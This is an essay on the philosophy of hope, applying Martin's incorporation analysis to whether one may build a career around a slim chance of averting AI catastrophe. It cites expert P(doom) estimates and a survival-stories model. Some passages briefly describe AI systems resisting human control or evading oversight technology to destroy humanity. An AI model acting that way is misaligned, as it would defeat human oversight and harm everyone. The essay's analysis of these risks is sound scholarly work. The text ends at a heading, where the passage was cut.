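# The Incorporation Analysis of Hope: Planning a Career or an Organisation Around an Unlikely Success in Averting AI Catastrophe

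## What the incorporation analysis says hope is

The incorporation analysis is a philosophical account of what people are doing when they hope for something. Adrienne Martin developed it in *How We Hope* (2013), with a focus on very sick people who hope for cures they will almost certainly not get. Her account bears on a practical question that she did not take up. Some people believe that advanced AI threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and that efforts to avert this catastrophe will probably fail. May someone who believes this still organise her life around averting it, by giving a career to the problem or founding an organisation to work on it?

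Someone who thinks success is unlikely cannot honestly be an optimist about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017) treats optimism as wanting an outcome and thinking it more likely than not, whereas people can hope for things they do not expect, such as a miraculous recovery. Whether such a person may hope for success, and how much planning that hope could justify, depend on what hope is.

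Under the older definition, which Martin calls the orthodox one, to hope for an outcome is to desire it and believe that it is possible but not certain. The philosopher J. P. Day gave a typical version in 1969 and allowed the probability to be arbitrarily small.

That definition nearly settles the question about AI. Anyone who wants catastrophe averted and puts the chance at one in a hundred already hopes, whether she leaves her job over it or never thinks about it again. Blöser and Stahl (2017) add in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* that the definition is a poor guide to what we have reason to hope for, because following it would mean hoping for every possible and desirable event.

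### Alan and Bess

Martin's case against the older definition starts from two imagined patients, Alan and Bess, who have advanced cancer and have exhausted the standard treatments. Both have enrolled in an early-phase trial, in which doctors first give an experimental drug to people, mainly to learn about its safety. Both understand that the drug has a less than 1% chance of working, and both badly want a cure.

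Stonestreet retells the case in a review of *How We Hope*. Alan says he joined the trial to help future patients. He also hopes for the cure, but he dwells on how improbable it is and seldom cites the hope to justify a decision or a mood. Bess says she joined because of the slim chance of a cure, and the bare possibility keeps her going. Martin calls what Bess does "hoping against hope", which means hoping strongly for something one values highly and thinks very unlikely.

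Martin stipulates that Alan and Bess want the cure equally and have the same credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. Their hopes still differ. The older definition includes only desire and belief about probability, so it cannot explain the difference, and Martin concludes that it is missing something.

The case is less artificial than it sounds. Martin came to it from medicine, and her 2023 curriculum vitae at Claremont McKenna College, where she teaches, lists a fellowship in clinical bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health from 2004 to 2006. Real patients also resemble Bess. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, a systematic review of qualitative studies of trial participants, found that patients generally accepted that the trial would probably not treat their disease and hoped that it would anyway. The studies disagreed about how well patients understood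 the trial. Martin's number does look pessimistic, since *The ‘false hope’ argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs* cites meta-analyses in which about 5% of early-phase patients responded to the drug. But a response falls far short of a cure, and the argument would be the same at 5%.

Ariel Meirav, another philosopher of hope, has a starker version, taken from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, in which one of the two people does not hope at all. Han-Pile's *Hope and Agency* presents it alongside Martin's. Andy and Red are in a high-security prison. Both want to be free, and both put the chance of escape at one in a thousand. Red grants that escape is possible but objects that the chance is only one in a thousand. Andy grants that the chance is only one in a thousand but insists that escape is possible. Although they agree on the facts, only Andy lives on the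 hope of escaping.

Sherman (2014), reviewing *How We Hope* in *Philosophy in Review*, thinks such pairs involve too many variables to refute the older definition. Perhaps Red regards escape as impossible for all practical purposes, in which case the definition needs only a small repair. Or perhaps the two people do not desire the outcome equally. On a common view, desiring something includes being disposed to think about it in certain ways, and someone demoralised by the odds may have lost that disposition. This complaint is fair, because Martin's argument depends heavily on the stipulation of equal desire. It matters less for the question about AI, which is what a person with a low credence can justify doing about her desire. Even a repaired version of the older definition would not cover justification.

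### The four elements

Martin keeps desire and credence and adds the judgement that there are sufficient reasons for certain feelings and activities directed at the outcome. Blöser and Stahl divide this account into four elements.

The analysis begins with the hoper's attraction to the outcome. Martin prefers "attraction" to "desire" because some philosophers use "desire" to mean seeing something as a reason, and at this stage she means only feeling drawn to it.

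The hoper also assigns the outcome a probability above 0 and below 1, since she takes it to be possible but uncertain. That probability can be as close to 0 as the evidence requires.

Martin's main addition is the licensing stance, in which the hoper sees the probability as good enough to permit treating her attraction to the outcome as a reason. Bess and Alan both put the probability at 1%. Without raising that estimate, Bess judges that it permits a great deal of hopeful thought and planning, while Alan judges that it permits only a little. Philip Pettit's rival account, cognitive resolve, instead has the strong hoper act as if the outcome were going to happen or were likely. Martin admits that the licensing stance is an odd mental state, since it neither aims to fit the world, as a belief does, nor moves us to change it, as a desire does. Stonestreet describes it as an attitude that does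 not motivate by itself but enables a person to adopt others that do.

Finally, the hoper uses the permission by treating her attraction, and whatever is attractive about the outcome, as a reason for hopeful activities. These include planning for the outcome (usually with a backup plan), imagining it, and looking forward to it. *Bringing new life in* quotes Martin's phrase that hoping "involves standing ready to offer a certain kind of justificatory rationale" for these activities. If a friend asks Bess how she can be so cheerful at such odds, Stonestreet imagines her conceding that the chance is remote and saying that she needs it to hold herself together. She need not have reasoned this way when the hope began. Stonestreet takes the account as a reconstruction that a hoper could recognise in herself on reflection, because otherwise it would not match the experience of simply finding oneself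 hoping.

Fredericks (2016), reviewing *How We Hope* in *Mind*, gives the example of hoping that someone will get the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending overturned. On Martin's account, she is drawn to that result and judges that she has adequate reason to enjoy picturing it and to spend time on strategy for bringing it about. She judges this partly because she treats her estimate of the chance as a sort of permission.

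The next table applies the four elements of Martin's account to AI, which she did not write about. The 5% in the table is arbitrary.

| Element | A person who hopes that AI catastrophe will be averted | Norms that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | She is drawn to a future in which humanity survives with its prospects intact | None |
| Probability assignment | She puts the chance of that future at 5% | Theoretical |
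| Licensing stance | She sees 5% as enough to permit planning around that future | Practical |
| Treating the attraction as a reason | She cites the worth of that future when she explains why she is retraining | Practical |

Theoretical norms require us to fit belief to evidence. The person in the table breaks them if she settles on 5% because 1% was too depressing. Practical norms require us to do what serves our ends, and Martin holds that only these apply to the licensing stance and to how the hoper uses it. No norm applies to attraction, which Martin classes with pain as a state that a person simply has and cannot have irrationally.

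Martin distinguishes the two kinds of fault with an example from the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel. A mother goes on hoping for her son's return despite strong evidence that he is dead. If she keeps hoping by deceiving herself about whether he could be alive, she breaks a theoretical norm. If she sees clearly that he cannot be alive and somehow takes the licensing stance anyway, her fault is probably practical. When the chance is small but real, the practical test concerns her scheme of ends, which is all her aims, ordered and fitted together. Martin takes this notion from John Rawls's idea of a rational life plan. It is hard to say how the test works at long odds, or whether anyone can choose to take the licensing stance.

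### The Kantian background

The word "incorporation" comes from Immanuel Kant. *O que é Incorporar um Motivo a uma Máxima* (Favaretto, 2023) examines a passage in his book on religion where he claims that no incentive can determine a free person to act unless she has incorporated it into her maxim, the rule she means to act on. Henry Allison, a modern interpreter of Kant, named this claim the Incorporation Thesis. Viljanen (2019) quotes him as saying that a desire "does not of itself constitute a reason for acting". It becomes one only when the person takes it up under some rule or principle. For example, a thirsty person drinks because she takes her thirst as a good enough reason to drink.

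Martin extends this idea from acting to hoping. Bess's attraction to a cure is at first just something that happens to her. It becomes part of her hope when she endorses it as a reason for her plans, daydreams and good moods.

Martin's analysis requires people to have two separate sources of motivation, attractions and judgements about reasons. Followers of David Hume recognise only desire, and some rationalists recognise only judgement. Martin argues that neither camp can explain how people stand back from what they want and deliberate about whether to go along with it. Sherman expects neither camp to be persuaded. A Humean, for instance, will say that Martin understands desire too narrowly and overlooks the calm, settled desires that could let people stand back. Fredericks thinks that the account of hope depends on Martin winning this dispute. That seems too strict for practical purposes,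 since Sherman, who is not persuaded by the theory, thinks that Humeans and rationalists could accept most of its practical conclusions.

The same background explains why Martin thinks hope has rather little power to motivate. In an earlier article, *Hopes and Dreams*, Martin (2010) argued that hope fundamentally moves people in the way any endorsed desire does, contrary to the popular idea that it has a motivating force of its own. Fantasising is a partial exception, because a fantasy can give someone reasons to modify her goals. In the book she also argues that hope is not always a helpful motive and can make people complacent. A discouraged AI safety researcher should therefore not count on hope for motivation that her wish for a good outcome doesn't already provide, and a comfortable sort of hope might even slow her down.

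### Why the small chance is not itself the reason

The claim that a chance permits an action is easily confused with the claim that the chance is the reason for it. Patients often talk as if the chance were the reason. In *Cause or Effect*, a study of how cancer patients live with an uncertain prognosis, one woman said that "even if there was a 1% chance, I was like it didn't matter", and the researchers describe her as seeing even the smallest possibility as a reason for hope. Philosophers can confuse the two claims when they read Martin. Han-Pile, a close critic, objects that Martin's account requires the hoper to keep a very low probability in mind and yet view it "as a reason for hope rather than for despair".

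Martin denies this. She calls the probability an enabling condition, which lets the attraction and the features that make the outcome attractive count as reasons. A driving licence works in a similar way. If a woman drives to Leeds because her aunt is ill, her licence makes driving one of the permitted ways to get there, but it isn't her reason for going.

There are good grounds for keeping the two apart. If a 1% chance were itself a reason to hope, it would be a reason to hope for anything with a 1% chance of happening, including things nobody wants. It would also give Alan and Bess the same reason, since they face the same odds, and the difference between their hopes would again be hard to explain.

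Suppose a woman who works on AI risk thinks the chance of averting catastrophe is 3%. On Martin's account, her reasons for doing the work lie in what would be saved, not in the 3%. A colleague who says "but it's only 3%" does not weaken those reasons. He is questioning whether 3% permits her to build a career on them. That is a reasonable question, and she should answer it rather than tell him how much is at stake. Likewise, if she put the chance at 6% last year, her reasons are not half as strong now, but she has to ask whether 3% still permits what 6% did.

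People who calculate expected value use probability differently. They multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, so halving the probability halves the value of trying. Martin's account does not rule out this calculation, and someone might reasonably consult it when she decides how much a given chance permits. But the calculation answers a different question, and a person could do it correctly without hoping for anything.

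### Hope in its fullest sense

Martin calls her analysis a "syndrome account". In medicine a syndrome is a cluster of signs that tend to occur together, and she thinks of hope as a similar cluster of feelings, ways of seeing and thinking, and motives. The four elements describe paradigm cases of hope in the fullest sense, and are not necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

Many ordinary hopes do not count as full-fledged hope on the incorporation analysis. Sherman gives the example of running late and hoping there will be no rush-hour traffic, even though he knows there will be and regards the hope as unreasonable. Martin calls such states "not full-fledged hope, but potentially worth calling ‘hope’ anyway". She also accepts that small children cannot fully hope until they have some grasp of reasons and justification, and that other animals lack the capacity. Sherman sees this as a drawback,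 and suggests that most dog owners would be surprised to learn that a dog waiting under the dinner table is not really hopeful.

As an account of the everyday word, Martin's has a real weakness here. Sherman's lighter addition to the older definition, that the hoper feels more cheered than dismayed when she considers the uncertain outcome, would avoid it. That would cover the dog, but it would leave out what makes Martin's account useful to an adult choosing a career, whom other people can fairly ask for her reasons. Feeling cheered by a 3% chance does not settle whether she should resign from her job. And because Martin's is a syndrome account, a person who merely catches herself hoping that things with AI will turn out well, and who would not defend any plan on the strength of it, still has something worth calling hope, though nothing yet that could justify a plan.

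### What Bess cannot do

Bess differs greatly from a person working on AI risk because she cannot affect her outcome. Since she enrolled, everything has depended on the drug and the disease. Blöser and Stahl emphasise this. When someone's own actions help decide an outcome, hope can be useful because it gets her to pursue that outcome. Bess's hope cannot be useful in that way, so its value to her must lie elsewhere. Her plans are for the years of good health she would have if the drug worked.

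The person working on AI risk may be able to shift the odds, so her plans include plans for bringing the outcome about. Martin rightly rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that to hope for an outcome is to set oneself to pursue it. Bess hopes with nothing left to pursue, and a baker can hope that AI catastrophe will be averted without doing anything about it. *Where There's Hope, There's Life*, a paper on hope in health care, stays closer to that view by combining Martin's approach with the one common in psychology, where hope is directed at goals. The combination suits a researcher with a programme of work better than it suits Bess.

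Han-Pile points out that people who hope for an outcome believe they can't bring it about alone, but that how much influence they have varies widely. A person waiting while surgeons operate on someone she loves has no control over the result, while a runner who hopes to win a race can train harder. The AI researcher is closer to the runner, although a great many other people's work also affects the result and her own share is probably tiny.

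Even a tiny share means the researcher's hope could do some good by helping to produce what she hopes for. It could also take far more from her than Bess's hope takes from Bess, who spends mostly attention on it, while the researcher may spend twenty years. Bess can take her probability from what doctors know about early-phase trials, and nothing she does next will change it. The researcher has to estimate hers, and the right estimate depends partly on what she and other people go on to do.

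## Stating what is hoped for and how likely it is

People who work on AI risk often say things like "I hope we make it". The licensing stance concerns the probability of one particular outcome, so the speaker has to say exactly what "making it" means before anyone can judge her hope. She then estimates that outcome's probability from the evidence, before asking what that probability permits.

Estimating the chance of success before asking what chance would justify the plan protects the estimate from bias. Someone who has already resigned from a good job to work on AI safety has a motive to find an estimate of 10% more convincing than one of 1%. If she first asks what chance would justify her plan, she may well conclude that the evidence supports exactly that chance. Martin's theoretical norms rule out letting the plan influence the estimate in this way.

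### Three outcomes that people call success

Ines is an invented researcher on a team that builds software for detecting deception in AI models. When she hopes for "success", she could mean any of these:

- Humanity averts AI catastrophe, by whatever means.
- Her team's software works well enough that AI companies use it.
- Her own work changes the result, so that humanity avoids a catastrophe it would have suffered without her.

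Her credences are 10%, 5% and 1 in 10,000. Dividing the hope in this way is an application of Martin's account.

Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, humanity averts catastrophe in 1,000, and AI companies use the software in 500. If both happen in 100, then catastrophe still happens in 400 of the 500 futures where Ines's team gets what it worked for, and humanity averts catastrophe without the software in 900 of the 1,000. Ines herself makes the difference in one of the 10,000 futures.

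Ines needs different evidence for each number. For the 10%, she has to weigh arguments about how AI will develop and what governments and companies will do about it. For the 5%, she can look at how often AI companies have adopted tools that outside teams built, which is closer to a track record. The 1 in 10,000 depends on how many other people work on the problem and on who would have taken her job if she had turned it down. If the runner-up would have done nearly the same work, the chance is smaller than it would seem from her talent alone.

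A hope for one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others. Suppose Ines tells her sister that a one-in-ten chance of saving the world is worth a career. That is humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that Ines makes the difference is a thousand times smaller, and if her plan makes sense only because she might make that difference, she has to ask whether a 1 in 10,000 chance permits it.

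People can also make the mistake in reverse. If the team's funder closes the project, the second and third of Ines's chances fall almost to zero, but on the numbers above humanity's chance falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. She would have good reason to grieve for the project, but its closure would give her very little reason to despair of humanity.

The attraction can differ too. Ines could ask herself how she would feel if a rival team solved the problem. If she would simply be delighted, she hopes that humanity averts catastrophe. If she would also be a little crushed, part of her hope is for the third outcome. There is nothing shameful in that, but that part of her hope is not about humanity's survival.

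It seems that Ines need not hope for the third outcome. People who fill sandbags before a flood hope that the wall will hold, without supposing that their own sandbag will decide it. She can likewise hope for humanity's survival and count her work among the activities directed at it. But the 10% then supports only taking some part in the effort. To show that a whole career is a better part to take than an annual donation, she needs an estimate of what her work adds.

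### What informed people estimate

Most published estimates concern the first outcome, but people usually state the probability of the opposite, P(doom), which is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and people differ over which scenarios count as doom. Comparing two estimates therefore requires checking what each one covers.

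Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the subject, puts the chance of extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI above 95%, according to a Wikipedia list cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim, so a reader could accept it and still give humanity a fair chance if she expected governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky's estimate implies that he thinks this is unlikely.

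AI researchers as a group are far less gloomy. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and asked some how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A Scientific American article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, criticised the framing of the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a team that read thousands of researchers' written worries and found that extinction was not the main one. This is compatible with the survey, since researchers can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about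 other things.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey that asked a narrower question. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

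These figures do not translate directly into chances of the catastrophe Ines fears. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and it could permanently lose control of its future while few people die. Each figure also assumes a particular pace of progress, so Ines would have to judge which pace is more likely before using either.

Some prominent people give estimates between the researchers' median and Yudkowsky's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

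*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the models probably learned their answers from much the same writing, including reports of the surveys.

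Most of these estimates imply that humanity has a 75% to 98% chance of averting catastrophe. On that view the first outcome is likely, and someone who wants it is an optimist in the ordinary sense. Ines assumes the chance is slim, but most surveyed experts reject that premise. Her third outcome is usually unlikely even on the experts' view. Someone who thinks humanity has a 95% chance will still usually think it very unlikely that his own work decides the matter, if only because humanity would probably have averted catastrophe without him.

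### Building an estimate from survival stories

Someone who distrusts both surveys and gut feelings can try to build a probability estimate from parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

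In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. Under oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulty. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would have to bind every competitor in a race. Powerful systems may compete with humans for resources and resist human control. Oversight must work almost perfectly for a very long time, although it depends on fallible people and devices.

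One estimates P(doom) by multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through all four. The table gives the worked cases from Cappelen and colleagues and adds the chance of survival. Each number under a story is the chance that the story comes true if those to its left have failed.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Survival |
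|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 34.4% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%, because the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable given the difficulties. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the probability of doom under 5%, she must then be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

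They also remark that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the ratio between their chances of destruction. The hope is for survival, and the optimist's chance of that is only about three times the pessimist's.

Even the pessimist in the table gives humanity about one chance in three. To arrive at 10%, Ines would have to give each of the four stories about a 2.6% chance once the earlier ones had failed. She may believe that, but she has to make each estimate separately, so she can check whether she has a reason for it. Perhaps she has never thought much about bans because her own work is on oversight. If she gave a ban even a 20% chance, her figure for survival would rise to at least 20%, whatever she thought of the other stories.

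The method also gives a reason to separate Ines's first two outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city is unharmed, nobody feels an urgent need to ban further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. So Ines's software could work, AI companies could use it, and its success could make catastrophe more likely. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing any one accident may barely affect the chance of a ban, but it certainly prevents the harm from that accident.

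The time frame matters as much as the stories do. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, over which small risks accumulate. If the risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Ines should therefore attach a date to her hope. Otherwise she may plan her next twenty years around a probability that was meant to cover millennia.

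Several philosophers published replies, of which Leonard Dung's matters most for an estimate. He argues that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might keep one another in check, so that none could destroy humanity even though nobody had aligned or overseen them. Every overlooked story makes the estimate of doom too high, so the method gives an upper bound. The traditional method adds up the ways AI could destroy humanity. It can overlook some of them, so it gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

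Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might stay away. He could have some other reason, but he probably won't. The comparison seems too reassuring, because people have long experience of friends skipping parties but none of superhuman AI.

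## Testing whether a slim chance permits the plan

Ines now has a probability for each outcome she hopes for, but she still has to work out what those probabilities permit her to do. On Martin's test, it is rational to treat one's attraction to an outcome as a reason for hopeful activities if those activities promote one's scheme of ends and do not push one's credence away from the evidence. Blöser and Stahl quote Martin's application of the test to Alan and Bess, in which she finds that "they may both be fully rational".

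Bess may need to devote much of her energy to the thought of a cure because she could not sustain her other aims without it. *Hope: Conceptual and normative issues* (Catherine Rioux, 2021) reports Martin's suggestion that Alan may need that energy to prepare for death. Neither is mistaken, because each attitude only has to suit the life of the person who holds it.

The scheme must be rational, so its aims must be compatible. If Ines wants to work seventy-hour weeks and also to raise two small children without help, she has to resolve that conflict before she can tell whether any hopeful plan serves her aims.

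The credence condition exists because hopeful activities can distort the estimate they depend on. Suppose Ines spends her evenings imagining a world that has come safely through the arrival of advanced AI. After a year, she has raised her estimate of humanity's chance of reaching it from 10% to 25%, though she has learned nothing new. The imagining may have made her happier and better at her job, but it still fails the test. Rioux points out that a hope can suit someone's ends while resting on a bad estimate, or rest on a good estimate while doing her no good.

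### Why no minimum probability follows

Martin's test compares a person's hopeful activities with her other aims. Because people's aims differ, the test can't set a cut-off, say 5%, below which nobody should plan on a hope.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people can hope at any probability above zero, but they dispute whether a *rational* hope needs some minimum chance. Han-Pile, in *Hope and Agency*, argues against writing a minimum into the definition of hope. She argues that nobody could say where to set it, since a chance that is ample for an optimist may be far too low for a pessimist, and that any minimum would exclude some of the strong hopes against the odds that most need explaining. She is discussing the definition, but a minimum for rational hope would be just as hard to set.

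The odds still matter in Martin's account. Rioux reports that Martin traces our low opinion of long-shot hopes to their practical irrationality, because people who hold them would often serve their ends better by giving them up. The smaller the chance, the more likely it is that time and money spent on the hope will achieve nothing. A smaller chance therefore permits less planning around the hope, other things being equal.

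### How much a chance permits

How much a slim chance permits varies. Stonestreet reads Martin as allowing that the same chance may permit one person to plan for the future and another only to fantasise. It can also permit the same person to do one thing but not another.

A chance of a cure that permits Bess to daydream need not permit her to take on a debt that depends on it. She could spend an hour picturing herself dancing at a granddaughter's wedding ten years from now, and it may be the best hour of her week. Suppose she also wants to take out a twenty-five-year mortgage that only her salary could pay. Her chance of a cure is the same as it was during the daydream, but if the drug fails, as it will in at least ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, her family will be left with the debt.

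In the AI case, Ines therefore has to ask separately whether a 10% chance permits her to read research papers at weekends, take a six-month course, resign from a secure job, or move her family to another country. The fact that she accepted the odds for the weekend reading does not show that they permit the move. Fredericks judges that the odds on *Citizens United* permit her to spend some time on strategy, but she would need a separate judgement before giving up her professorship for it.

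Even activities that take little effort can fail the test. An hour of daydreaming is harmless, but four hours a day would crowd out most of what Bess has left to do.

### What has to serve the scheme of ends

The phrase "promotes her ends" is vague. Blöser and Stahl find three things in Martin's account that might have to fit the person's scheme of ends: the outcome she hopes for, the aims of her hopeful activities, and the effects of engaging in them. They think none of these explains why hopes like Bess's are rational.

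If the outcome is what counts, Bess is permitted to hope because a cure would serve nearly everything else she wants. But her daydreams cannot make a cure more likely, and a cure would be just as good for her without them. So the value of a cure does not show that her daydreaming serves any of her ends.

The same reading looks right for Ines, because she can affect her outcome. Blöser and Stahl accept it as plausible where the outcome depends at least partly on what the hopeful person does. When Ines plans an experiment or persuades a good engineer to join her team, she makes it slightly more likely that someone will catch a deceptive AI system in time. Humanity's survival would serve almost every other end she has, so planning that makes it more likely straightforwardly promotes her scheme of ends.

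This justifies less than she might like, though. Survival serves a baker's ends as well as hers, and if that were enough, every baker should retrain. Her working plans therefore have to rest on her own 1 in 10,000 chance, weighed against what she gives up. The justification also covers only activities that affect the odds. When she spends an evening imagining the gratitude of future generations, she has no more effect on the odds than Bess does, so she needs some other reason for it.

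Perhaps, then, it is the aims of the activities that must fit. Blöser and Stahl object that fantasising and looking forward to something are about something but don't have aims in this sense. Planning does have an aim, but that aim can be good for reasons unrelated to the hope. Their example is a chemist who hopes to win the Nobel Prize and saves a little every month for sightseeing when he goes to collect it. Having money for a trip suits his plans even if he never wins, so the saving is reasonable. But that doesn't make it reasonable for him to treat the attraction of a Nobel Prize as his reason for saving.

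People who retrain for work on AI safety often give the chemist's defence, that even if nothing comes of the work, they will have learned machine learning and will always be able to find a job. This may be an excellent reason to retrain, but it would be equally good for someone who had never thought about catastrophe. It therefore cannot show that a slim chance of averting catastrophe permits the plan.

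That leaves the effects of hoping, which seem closest to what Martin has in mind when she says that Bess may need her hope to hold her life together. Blöser and Stahl think this makes hope too easy to justify, because any lift in mood would make a hope rational, whatever it was about, as long as it had no serious drawbacks. If a lottery ticket cheered Bess as much as the drug trial does, hoping to win would be just as rational for her as hoping for a cure.

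They also describe a cancer patient who would be better off overall if she hoped, but who refuses because to her such a hope would betray a childish expectation that things always work out. Their other case is a political activist who gets no recognisable benefit from hoping for change but still has reason to go on hoping.

The patient is a weaker counterexample than Blöser and Stahl suppose. If she cares that much about being clear-eyed, being clear-eyed is one of her ends, and a hope she would despise in herself does not promote her ends as a whole. Martin could agree that she should refuse it. But then a person's scheme of ends has to include the sort of person they want to be as well as what they want to achieve, and the test is no longer a simple matter of weighing advantages against disadvantages. The activist is harder for Martin to accommodate, and Blöser and Stahl build their own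 account on cases like hers.

### Hopes that are part of who someone is

Blöser and Stahl propose that certain hopes are rational because they help make up a person's practical identity, a term from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A practical identity is a set of commitments that make a person's life seem worth living to her and determine what she treats as a reason. A parent, for instance, takes her child's needs as reasons, and part of being a parent is hoping that the child will be happy. They call such hopes fundamental, and contrast them with prosaic ones like hoping for good weather at a garden party.

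Only some of the hopes that come with a role are fundamental to it. A philosopher who hopes for a particular post in her faculty could lose that hope and still be a philosopher. But if she lost all hope of ever having a worthwhile philosophical discussion, it would be hard to say what was left of the role.

Blöser and Stahl keep Martin's four elements but change what justifies a person in taking the licensing stance. Martin treats the hope as a means to her ends, whereas they treat it as part of her identity. They think this gives her a reason to keep hoping that may outweigh a cost-benefit calculation.

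This may explain why a hope is hard to drop without justifying it. Suppose Ines has worked on AI risk for fifteen years and met her husband and most of her friends through it. She would find it painful to conclude that her work is futile. But a gambler who has spent fifteen years on a system for roulette would feel the same, and nobody thinks his pain makes the system any better.

Blöser and Stahl answer, following Charles Taylor, that a person can only decide whether to become someone else by the values she has now. By those values the change may be a real loss, as it would be for a religious person to stop seeing anything as sacred. They also hold that a fundamental hope gets its value from the identity it belongs to, which has to be morally valuable. A mafioso who hopes to get better at blackmail has no such justification, however central blackmail may be to his sense of himself.

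The requirement of a valuable identity is the main thing that distinguishes Ines from the mafioso. It also partly returns her to the question she started with, because whether it is worth being a person who works on AI risk depends partly on whether the work does any good. But caring what happens to humanity is admirable even in someone who fails, and it would be a loss if she stopped caring. So fundamental hope can justify Ines in continuing to hope that humanity will survive, even when hoping brings her no benefit.

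It does much less to justify a plan. Blöser and Stahl deliberately leave aside the reasons for taking up new hopes, so a student choosing between medicine and AI safety gets no help from an identity she has not yet acquired. They also say that a committed activist's identity includes the ability to hope when a promising movement comes along, but does not require her to hope for success in any particular course of events. Ines could likewise give up on her team's software and remain the person she is.

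### Whether a hope can be too strong for its odds

The standards discussed so far concern what a hope does for the person who has it or how it belongs to her life. Milona and Stockdale (2018), in *A Perceptual Theory of Hope*, think that hope resembles an emotion and, like an emotion, can fit or fail to fit its object. Laughter fits a funny joke. If the joke is also cruel, that may be a reason not to laugh, but it doesn't make the joke less funny.

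An emotion has to fit in both shape and size. Hoping for a tasty dinner has the right shape, because a tasty dinner is a good thing, but being overwhelmed by that hope has the wrong size, because dinner doesn't matter that much. Milona and Stockdale doubt that Bess's hope has the right size when her chance of a cure is 1%. Even if it does, they say, the same hope would be far too strong if the odds were a trillion to one, although the cure would be worth just as much to her. They also think an intense hope that all social oppression will end in one's lifetime is too strong. That outcome would be wonderful, but the hope makes the prospect seem much more encouraging than it is.

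They explain this by saying that to hope is to perceive reasons to pursue something, roughly as to fear something is to perceive it as dangerous. A higher chance of success strengthens those reasons, so Bess has more reason to seek a cure through the trial if the drug is more likely to work. Martin thinks the probability only permits Bess's reasons to count and doesn't add to their weight. Unlike Martin, they can therefore find fault with a hope that suits a person's life perfectly even when the person's credence is sound.

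Rioux doubts that the verdict about size adds anything. She suggests that a strong hope for something very unlikely may be acceptable if and only if the desire in it is fitting and hoping is practically rational. A desire is fitting when its object is valuable and the desire is in proportion to that value. Bess's desire to live is clearly fitting, so the only remaining question is the practical one of whether so much hope is good for her. Milona and Stockdale's own remarks support Rioux here. They say that Bess might use her mental energy more fruitfully by making the most of her remaining time, and Martin's test already covers that sort of consideration.

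The trillion-to-one case is harder to explain away. If Bess were as buoyant at a trillion to one as she would be at even odds, and the buoyancy did her nothing but good, something would still seem wrong. The most likely explanation is that the odds she states don't affect how she thinks. So the size of a hope is a useful sign of a problem, even if Rioux is right that it is not a separate standard. Ines could ask herself whether she would plan any differently if humanity's chance were 1% instead of 10%. If not, she probably isn't treating the 10% as a permission.

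The weight of Ines's reasons to work on the problem again depends on how much her work adds to the chance of success. Milona and Stockdale's example doesn't show how this differs from the overall chance, because Bess has no chance of a cure except through the trial. On their standard, Ines may be greatly encouraged by humanity's prospects and only slightly by her own prospects of making a difference.

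### A threshold that moves with the cost

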